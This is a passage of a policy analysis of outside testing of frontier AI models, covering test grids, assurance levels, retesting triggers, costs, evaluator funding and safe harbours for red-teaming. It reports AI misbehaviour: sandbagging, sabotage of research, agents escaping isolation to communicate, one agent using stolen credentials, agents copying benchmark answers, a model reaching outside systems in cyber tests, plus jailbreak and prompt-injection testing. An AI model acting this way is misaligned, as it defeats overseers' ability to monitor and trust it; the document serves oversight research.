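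Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". This wording makes it hard for an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability to tell whether the company has broken its promise. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero for looking for unknown risks, because they concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The same focus limits the Belfer Center's count, which used developers' frameworks to decide what was a hazard, so a study showing that chatbots reinforce delusions might not qualify.

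The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B− in 2026, a more generous assessment than the 34% score from the non-profit SaferAI, even though SaferAI supplied the indicators and evidence they used. Anthropic had revised its framework between the two assessments, but the scales also differ. Stelling and colleagues compared each company with practice in mature, dangerous industries, and gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. The institute's reviewers had more discretion in grading. Neither method measures whether a company keeps its commitments.

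## Proposals for widening test coverage as capability grows

A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model for dangerous hacking skills even if they tested only one version, in English, for a week. Gaps in test coverage are easier to see on a grid of risk areas, product versions, settings and languages, with each combination marked as tested or skipped.

### The size of the grid

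Suppose a company sells one model as four products: a chatbot, an API, a coding agent and a customer-service assistant. Testers want to check each product in six risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and harm to mental health. Testing in English, Spanish and Hindi, with the company's filters on and off, gives 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. The total rises to 432 if each product has three agent configurations, in which the model only answers, uses tools with a person approving every step, or works unattended.

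If nothing fails, 300 trials per combination put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Running that many trials for every combination takes 129,600 runs, and testers would have to repeat many of them after the next release. Some combinations hardly matter, such as a customer-service assistant doing AI research, but real companies have more than four products. Brundage and colleagues mention previews for business partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" when testers examine the most visible product and miss a riskier one.

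Testers with an ordinary account can't run half of the 432 combinations, because they can't switch off a closed model's filters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with EU law on the most advanced models, would let independent evaluators run some of these. It asks companies to give enough of them free access, after release, to a model's most capable version, its version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both.

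Software testers often save work by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. In this grid, 24 well-chosen combinations cover every pair, including each risk area in each product and each product in each language, and take 7,200 runs. Because they include only a third of the 72 possible groupings of risk area, product and language, they can miss a failure that depends on three settings at once, such as a weapons answer that appears only in Hindi and only in the coding agent.

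Testers can also test every combination briefly before testing any of them thoroughly. Running 30 trials of all 432 combinations takes 12,960 runs. Thirty trials have a 96% chance of revealing a combination that fails 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that fails 1% of the time. Testers can then run hundreds of trials on the combinations that failed or could do the most harm. The Commission's code has a similar structure, with quick, often automated tests throughout a model's life and a broader or full assessment when the results warrant one.

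### Rules for choosing what to test

Testers who put the most severe harms first would start with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the EU code's safety rules, lists these and large-scale manipulation as the four risks that companies must always assess. Even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is valuable, which is a strong reason to test for the most severe harms first. But this approach neglects smaller, more common harms. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies and the EU code only partly covered social harms, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, and that California's and New York's frontier AI laws left them out.

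Choosing by number of users would correct some of this, since a chatbot with millions of users can hurt many people even if it rarely fails. But the rule works badly when a smaller product fails much more often. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails dangerously in one in a million, while a coding agent has 100,000 sessions a day and fails dangerously in one in a hundred. The chatbot has 100 dangerous failures a day and the agent has 1,000, yet testers following this rule would choose the chatbot. The EU code avoids this problem by requiring companies to consider a model's most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

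A third approach is to tie outside testing to the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers suggest that outsiders may only need to confirm selected results when a model is far from any threshold, but should also test it with their own methods when it is closer to one. When outsiders repeat a company's tests, the Forum recommends choosing results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

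This concentrates effort where a mistake could change a decision, but someone first has to measure how close the model is to the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. Outside testers could reasonably do the same and treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear.

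Testers can sample at random without first deciding where the danger is likely to be, and a company can't prepare for the specific tests because it can't predict them. Suppose 22 of the 432 combinations are unsafe. If testers draw 24 at random, they have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 22. If all 24 pass, and the tests would catch any unsafe combination, testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 50 of the 432 are unsafe. But testers who sample at random spend most of their effort on harmless combinations. If only one combination is unsafe, but catastrophically so, they have a one in 18 chance of drawing it.

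Testers can learn from incidents about failures that nobody had imagined, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. But incidents are a poor guide to the worst harms, because testers learn about an incident only after something has gone wrong and someone has reported it.

Brundage and colleagues report that assessors now choose their work partly by a system's expected risk and partly by how much they would learn. A reasonable plan would devote most test runs to severe harms where the model is near a threshold, select perhaps a fifth at random, and add a test for each new kind of incident. Keeping the random selections secret from the company until testing starts probably matters more than their exact share.

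### Four levels of assurance

Two testers can examine the same combination and justify very different degrees of confidence in their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence is justified. The access levels described earlier cover what testers can see, whereas an assurance level also reflects how much time they had, how much of the company they examined, and how much they relied on the company's own claims. A high level doesn't mean that a model is safe, since auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

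| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, raw reasoning, control over filters, some internal documents | Run their own capability tests, try some attacks, interview key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice |
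| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, incident and decision records | Repeat some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging, check that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any relevant process or person | Monitor changes continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
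| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, model weights, data centres | Inspect without warning, check the hardware, use several independent audit teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and pointed to early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

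Events since then suggest that AAL-2 is feasible but not yet routine. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic roughly matched what AAL-2 calls for in length, interviews and internal records, but it examined the pace of research rather than whether a product's safeguards worked. No assessment described so far comes close to AAL-3.

Most tests through an ordinary account fall short even of AAL-1. The assurance level matters mainly when the results are reassuring, because it helps a reader decide how much to trust them. An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff had followed the release procedure.

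### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically. For this to work, an auditor would record the model version, the safeguards, how people access the product, and which changes would require a new test. For example, a finding that a coding agent doesn't attack outside computers might hold only while its internet access is off. If the company turned that access on, the finding would lapse that day, even if the model hadn't changed.

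Conditions work better when auditors attach them to individual findings. Suppose an auditor approves the four products in the example, and each then undergoes an average of 0.86 undisclosed changes a year, the rate Chauvin and colleagues found. The chance that at least one changes within three months is about 58%, before counting announced updates. With separate conditions, a change to the coding agent wouldn't cancel the findings about the chatbot.

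It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should require a new test. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every reworded system prompt cancelled a finding, auditors would spend nearly all their time retesting. But if findings lapsed only when a new model was released, a company could add powerful tools to an old one without losing its approval. The Commission's code leaves the first attempt at identifying relevant changes to companies, which must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would fail and update their report if one occurs. Outside testers could use this list, but companies only have to publish summaries of these reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

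### What should trigger new tests

A jump in capability is the clearest reason to test again. Under the European Commission's code, a company must reassess a model if its abilities change materially, including through further training or more computing power during use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before release, and if it reaches "Critical", the company must also have them during development.

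Words such as "materially" and "significantly" leave much to the company's judgement. A fixed number would be clearer, but it can also cover the wrong models. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed its rules for such models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warn in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. A measure of initial training also misses improvements from later reinforcement learning or from letting a model think for longer.

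The code also exempts a model from independent testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. This could spare testers repeat work after a trivial update. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for error, but equal scores are weak evidence of equal capability if the benchmarks are saturated.

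New tools and permissions can change a model's risks even if the model itself stays the same. A chatbot that gains access to email can leak a private message or send a fraudulent one. Under the code, such access is a reason to reassess the risks, and a company that adds it deliberately must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Anthropic's conditions for an extra analysis concern more capable or riskier models and don't mention tools. The company might therefore not assess a model's new email access until its next regular risk report, which is due every three to six months.

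Agents that work unattended for longer need new tests because small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, independent of earlier steps. A 20-step session has a 0.2% chance of including one, while a 5,000-step session has a 39% chance. Real failures may not be independent, so testers need to run long sessions instead of extrapolating from short ones. The EU code lists a model's degree of autonomy as a source of risk, and Anthropic's regular reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

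A wider release increases the number of rare failures and brings in different users. A product that testers checked with programmers in mind may respond badly to a distressed teenager. Companies that follow the code can use growth in user access as a trigger for quick tests.

The code requires a company to reconsider its safety case if a serious incident materially undermines it. Near misses and incidents involving similar models count too, so an accident at one company can give its competitors a reason to retest. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in August. After an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

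Better test methods can also trigger a reassessment under the code, which is useful for outsiders. If a university group shows that an established test misses a dangerous ability, companies may have to reassess models that passed the test, even though the models haven't changed.

Testing on a regular schedule catches changes that nobody noticed. Under the code, a company should update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Shorter deadlines can lower the quality of the tests. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a reasonable trade-off, but Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in about five months in 2026,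 so a six-month schedule alone could miss two of them.

Companies still apply most of these triggers to themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. The July 2026 version of the policy guarantees a full outside review only in limited cases, mainly when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold, so a report on such a model would now require a full outside review if it were heavily redacted.

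### One model at three stages

A hypothetical model starts as a chatbot, becomes an agent with tools, and later helps with AI research. The table shows the tests an outside team might add at each stage.

| Stage | What is new | Tests to add | Combinations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Public conversations in three languages | Knowledge useful for weapons and hacking, jailbreaks, manipulation, long conversations with simulated users in distress | 24 |
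| Tool-using agent | Browsing, email and code, with approval at first and later unattended | Hidden instructions in web pages, destructive mistakes in routine work, behaviour when something blocks a task, honesty about results, long sessions | 60 |
| Contributor to AI research | Designs and runs experiments, including some for its successor | Research ability, sabotage of code, data or tests, effort on safety work, how much misbehaviour the company's monitoring catches | 8 |

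The chatbot has four risk areas, three languages and two filter settings, which makes 24 combinations. The agent adds loss of control as a fifth risk area and can work with or without approval, so it has 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. The research version works unattended and only in English, so its four relevant risk areas and two filter settings add eight more.

When a company turns a chatbot into an agent, testers can keep the old results only if the chatbot itself hasn't changed. If the company retrained the model to use tools, testers should repeat at least a sample of the old tests. They also can't assume that the agent will refuse whatever the chatbot refused. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that strings together many actions. For example, it might refuse to plan a break-in but carry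 out each step when the steps arrive as separate, innocent-looking tasks.

The research stage adds the fewest combinations but probably the most work. Testers can't realistically run 300 trials of a project that takes an agent a week, so they would need fewer, longer trials, along with records of the model's real work. Anyone with access to the released version could measure its research ability or plant an opportunity for sabotage in a simulated project. Testing the company's monitoring would require an arrangement closer to AAL-2.

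Anthropic's policy also warns that at this stage AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A team that uses the model being tested, or a closely related one, to write or grade tests would therefore need people or an unrelated model to check a sample of that work.

Company frameworks have begun to cover unreleased models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around the company's oversight.

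### Objections to wider testing

A larger grid still covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. Brundage and colleagues checked their four risk categories for gaps against the latest 300 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The categories covered every case that involved a frontier system and significant harm. This is less reassuring about new dangers than about familiar ones, because the database contains only events people have already recognised as incidents. The researchers also deliberately left out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills as they rely more on AI.

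The EU code tries to reduce this problem by requiring open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list and look for unexpected behaviour. They can find a new row for the grid this way. But if they find nothing, they don't get a failure rate as they would from 300 defined trials, so they need both kinds of testing. Even both together might not have revealed that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents would find a way to communicate.

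A second worry is that companies will work to pass a checklist instead of making their products safe. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. If a company knew which 24 combinations testers would try, it could fix those and leave the other 408 alone. Official standards also take years to change, while AI capabilities can change in months. Anthropic's policy includes a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures led to good decisions.

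Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change. They would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. Too much freedom creates a different problem, because companies could shop around for a lenient auditor. Secret random selection, together with public standards for what auditors must report, would probably address much of both problems. These safeguards won't help if the company can choose an auditor who doesn't look hard.

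The last objection, that no amount of testing proves a model safe, is correct, and Brundage and colleagues accept that even AAL-4 would offer no absolute guarantee. But testing can prove that a product is unsafe, and clean results can put an upper bound on how often it fails under stated conditions. The EU code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working.

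If too much uncertainty remains, the company can reduce what it offers. In the example, withdrawing the unattended configuration from all four products would cut the grid from 432 combinations to 288 and remove many of the hardest ones to test. The company could restore that configuration one product at a time as testers caught up.

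## What testing costs in money, staff, computing and time

Outside tests vary widely in price. FAR.AI's cheapest universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of API credits at OpenAI in six days.

### What each part of a test costs

The main costs of a test built on long tasks are designing the tasks, timing people on them, running the model, grading its work and reporting the results. Evaluators publish far more about the cost of running models than about the other costs.

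Even reusing someone else's tasks takes work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week until the team built shared software that cut this to hours. New tasks take more work, because someone has to invent each one, write its scoring program and check that a solution exists. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, though it may not have covered the whole cost.

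Timing how long people take to do tasks is expensive, partly because many attempts can't be used. Kwa and colleagues had about 460 human attempts at METR's longer tasks and used 286. Some of the others were at tasks outside the study, but in other cases people failed or broke the rules, for instance by using AI tools. METR recorded participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. According to The Decoder, METR valued expert work at $150 an hour in a later comparison of people and AI agents.

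Running costs depend on the model, the task and the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or less than $2 a run. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real faults in open-source software, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs from 8 cents a task for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a related benchmark that includes images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model.

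Published costs can be a very poor guide to the cost of a new test. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on one leaderboard differed from standardised estimates based on token use by a factor of up to 11.7. A pilot run that uses only medium-difficulty tasks can also underestimate the cost of the full benchmark.

Figures for grading and reporting are scarce. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which would cost $108,000 at $100 an hour, but the total includes interviews and data analysis as well as writing.

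### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. The evaluator runs a model ten times on each task at $50 a run, and pays three people $100 an hour each to do every task. The table also shows the cost if each task takes five times as long. All the rates and hours are illustrative.

| Cost | Assumption | 16-hour tasks | 80-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
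| Task design | 40 hours a task | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Human comparison runs | Three people on every task | $480,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Model use | 1,000 runs at $50, or $250 for the longer tasks | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Expert grading | 15 minutes a run, or 75 for the longer tasks | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Reporting | Two people for four weeks | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | | $987,000 | $3,207,000 |

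People's time makes up about 95% of the first total and 92% of the second. The human runs could easily cost more than this. If a quarter of attempts gave no usable completion time, getting three usable times for each 16-hour task would cost $640,000, or $960,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

But the evaluator pays for the tasks and the human times only once. Testing a second model on the 16-hour tasks would cost $107,000. The average cost per model is $283,000 if the evaluator tests five models before the tasks saturate, and about $136,000 if it tests 30. When progress is faster, the tasks saturate after fewer models, so each result costs more even if the price of running a model stays the same.

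An evaluator could save money by asking experts to estimate how long tasks take, as METR did for most of its longest ones, or by hiring less experienced people. Either method could bias all the times in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of four hours could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. Evaluators can test whether a jailbreak or cyberattack works without timing people, which makes those tests much cheaper.

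Wide coverage is expensive even without human runs. In the earlier example of a company with four products, 300 trials of each of the 432 combinations took 129,600 runs, which would cost about $6.5 million at $50 each. Many would be short conversations that cost far less, but trials of agents working unattended could cost more.

### Why falling prices help less than they seem to

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, the $50,000 of model use in the worked budget would cost about $3,800 a year later, but the total would fall by less than 5% because people's time would cost the same.

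Safety testers often won't get even that saving, because the 13-fold figure follows the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, and testers have to run whichever model has just come out, at its own price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold. The newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. If running costs kept rising at that rate for a year, the $50,000 would become $150,000 to $900,000, and the top of that range would nearly match all the other costs combined.

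Falling AI prices also increase the amount of testing needed. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, an ability that only one expensive model has today could soon be available in many cheap ones, each with its own safeguards to test.

Testers can cut costs by running fewer tasks or stopping runs early. *EarlyEval* predicts from an agent's first steps whether the agent will succeed, so that runs can be stopped early. On three benchmarks, this saved steps and tokens while largely preserving success rates and rankings. Early stopping suits a leaderboard better than a safety test, because a predictor trained on older agents could end a run before it produces a rare but important result, such as an attack that works after hours of failure.

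### Budgets and staff of the main evaluators

The figures in this table cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The British figure follows from the Associated Press report that the American centre receives about an eighth as much as the British one.

| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Annual budget |
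| CAISSI, the American government's centre | $10 million | Annual funding |
| METR | About $8.2 million | Operating budget reported in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | One grant for general support, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion | Computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 |

Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a charity-data page, gives METR's figure, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives Anthropic's. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, METR's budget would pay for less than two hours of the company's computing, and the British institute's would pay for about 18 hours. Part of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, so its spending on its own safety tests would be a better comparison. METR's budget also leaves out the value of the free tokens it receives from developers. No plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

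Epoch AI does much more than test models, and its grant may have to last several years. A separate $600,000 grant for its computing budget in July 2026 is a better guide to what a research group spends on using models.

Staff are probably a tighter limit than money. METR lists at least 25 technical staff and seven people in operations. The six people it placed at Anthropic in October could be nearly a quarter of its technical staff. Earlier in the year, it lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

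Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people to do the job. Whether that is true for one company depends on how much of the company's work METR tries to examine, but the shortage is clear for the whole industry. An assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic, done twice a year at each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, would take 486 person-weeks a year, or more than ten people working full time. That would use over 40% of METR's technical staff, not counting any testing of released products.

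Hiring is hard because people who can do this work can usually earn more at the companies they would be testing. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that finding excellent researchers and engineers is the central constraint on its growth, and that fundraising limits recruitment because pay at AI companies has risen so much. Deeper access also adds overheads. METR (2026) increased its security spending after attackers stole one of its API keys and used a substantial amount of credit.

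Shared software can save some of this time. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also thinks periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessing each model at release. This could also save work, since one review could have covered all three Fable models that Anthropic released between June and November.

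### How long testers get

Extra staff and money can't fully make up for a short testing window. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

METR's standard process takes one or two weeks when the tasks, human completion times and software are already in place. A tester with less than a week can therefore run a prepared set of tests and perhaps investigate the strangest results, but has little time to repeat the tests after finding a fault in the scaffold or to design new ones for unexpected behaviour.

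Computers can run a thousand attempts side by side, but people still have to read them. The 250 hours of grading in the worked budget would require more than six people in a five-day window, compared with two in a 20-day window. A person can't finish an 80-hour task in a working week, so the evaluator must have timed people on it before the model arrived. A study of how much the model helps people would also be hard to fit into five days if it needed more than a few days of their work.

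A short testing period mainly makes reassuring results less reliable, because testers have less time to find the set-up that would reveal an ability. Charnock and colleagues add that more time can also reduce false alarms, because testers can rerun surprising results.

Longer tests require the developer to assign staff and may delay a release. If Anthropic had given testers 20 working days before each of its three Fable releases, testing would have taken 12 weeks in a period of about five months. The delays could have been shorter if testing had overlapped with development, though testers would then have examined earlier checkpoints. Outsiders who test after release don't delay it, but by then people are already using the product.

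### Using AI to expand capacity

If staff are the main constraint, AI could take on more of the testing, though it isn't yet much help with deciding what to test. In November, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

AI is more useful for reading transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search agents' logs on four benchmarks. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data to its agent, which invalidated results they had paid for. In cases like these, a person can check the flagged passage quickly, so a false alarm wastes little time, but a problem the AI misses is harder to notice.

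The Hugging Face investigators tested this approach on a much larger scale, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Albergotti, the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, one person would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, to read them. At $100 an hour, that would cost $10 million, compared with $400,000 for the AI analysis.

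But the analysis agents made errors that a careful person would probably have avoided. Some adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating and described their conduct too charitably. One did not identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the agents' own unauthorised message board.

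Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote in a post kept by The Code/X Archive that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under investigation. If testers need the best models to understand what other advanced models did, they have to pay for the best models, which limits how much they can save as AI gets cheaper.

A second AI reviewer may share the first one's bias and miss the same errors. People could instead check a random sample of the verdicts. About 385 checks would show the share of wrong verdicts to within five percentage points. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 96 hours and cost about $9,600. That cost is small compared with a $400,000 analysis, but the time is two-thirds of the three investigators' combined 144 working hours at OpenAI, assuming eight-hour days. A random sample could also miss a rare but crucial mistake. AI assistance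 lets a small team cover far more material, but the team needs time to check the AI's work.

### Who pays, and what that does to independence

Companies could pay for testing, since they have the most money and benefit from the results, but an evaluator that depends on a few large customers may be reluctant to upset them. OpenAI's offer to pay testers regardless of their results removes the incentive to report a particular result in one contract, but a critical tester may still worry about getting the next one. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of evaluators' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund testing.

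METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it makes "significant" use of free tokens. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's credits were worth about 5% of METR's reported 2025 budget. Redwood Research said OpenAI also allowed unusually high rates of use so the investigators could analyse the data quickly. A company could make such work impractical by withdrawing this help, even if it had never paid the evaluator.

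A company can still influence what evaluators study when they refuse its payment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Their agreement with the company still excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation, which were among the questions an outsider would most want answered.

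An evaluator funded by donations does not have to please a customer. METR's donors include foundations and individuals, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But donors can change their priorities or favour the risks that most interest them. This matters more when one donor supplies much of the money, as Coefficient Giving did with its $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI.

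Governments can provide steady funding and don't depend on AI companies for income. But their testers are more exposed to politics, and the American centre's small budget shows how weak government support can be. Public money can also reach private evaluators. The British institute is one of METR's funders, and METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. These arrangements spread the risk, as long as neither government can stop METR from publishing.

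An insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous product that testers wrongly approved, so it has a reason to pay for strict tests. It has much less reason to pay for tests of harms that its policies exclude, or of catastrophes too large for it to cover. The insurer might also keep its test results private. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, because companies and insurers need to know who would pay for a loss.

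With a pooled levy, every developer would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the testers, so no developer could reward a lenient tester with more work or drop a harsh one. If Anthropic kept spending at its third-quarter rate, a levy of 0.1% on computing and infrastructure spending would raise about $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly five times METR's 2025 budget.

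American accounting has a partial precedent. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. A levy that also paid for the tests would make evaluators more independent of developers, but it would make the body that distributes the money very powerful. Developers would have a strong incentive to control its board, and an evaluator that fell out with the body might have no other source of funding.

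## Permission to test: contracts, laws and the dispute over who should do it

An evaluator with enough money and staff still needs permission to test. Testing safeguards means trying to get around them, and AI companies typically forbid this in their terms of service, the contract that anyone opening an account accepts.

### Account bans and safe harbours

A company can enforce its terms by closing the tester's account. FAR.AI's comparison of four models took several hundred thousand prompts, and such traffic looks much like the real attacks that a company's abuse monitoring is meant to catch. A ban halfway through a study leaves the tester with too few runs and no way to check whether the company has fixed the problems found. Bans probably also skew the published evidence, because the people who attack a model hardest are the most likely to lose their accounts or to decide in advance that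 the test isn't worth the risk.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a GPT-4-era review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' terms did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security, and AI companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Researchers could apply for special access, but according to the full brief, some of these programmes didn't respond. Applicants who heard nothing had to keep waiting or break the rules and risk losing their accounts. In March 2024 the reviewers published an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, that called for a safe harbour.

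A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta offered legal protections for security research, but not for research on whether a model was safe or trustworthy. Someone who showed that a chatbot leaked other users' messages was therefore better protected than someone who showed that it encouraged self-harm. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their promises weakest when a finding embarrasses the company.

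HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, offers standard safe-harbour wording for AI research. Researchers might lose its protection if they withhold findings until the company pays, do unnecessary damage, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competitor. The wording covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. This is a serious limit for tests of agents, because an agent that browses the web or sends email may affect organisations that have not adopted the wording.

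The largest developers have mostly made narrower arrangements. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-team network from applicants and commissions their work, which for some is five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to study safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines what it accepts as good-faith security research. Invitations and reporting channels, such as Anthropic's for cyber jailbreaks, are useful, but they are not a general promise not to punish uninvited testers.

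Companies can't easily tell researchers from attackers, who can send the same prompts and claim to be researchers. A company could still offer a safe harbour without switching off its filters or automatic bans. Researchers could register a study with an independent body before they start, and the company could agree to restore any banned accounts if that body confirmed they had kept to the plan.

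### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators who work inside companies face different restrictions, mostly set by their contracts. On 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, an industry group published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

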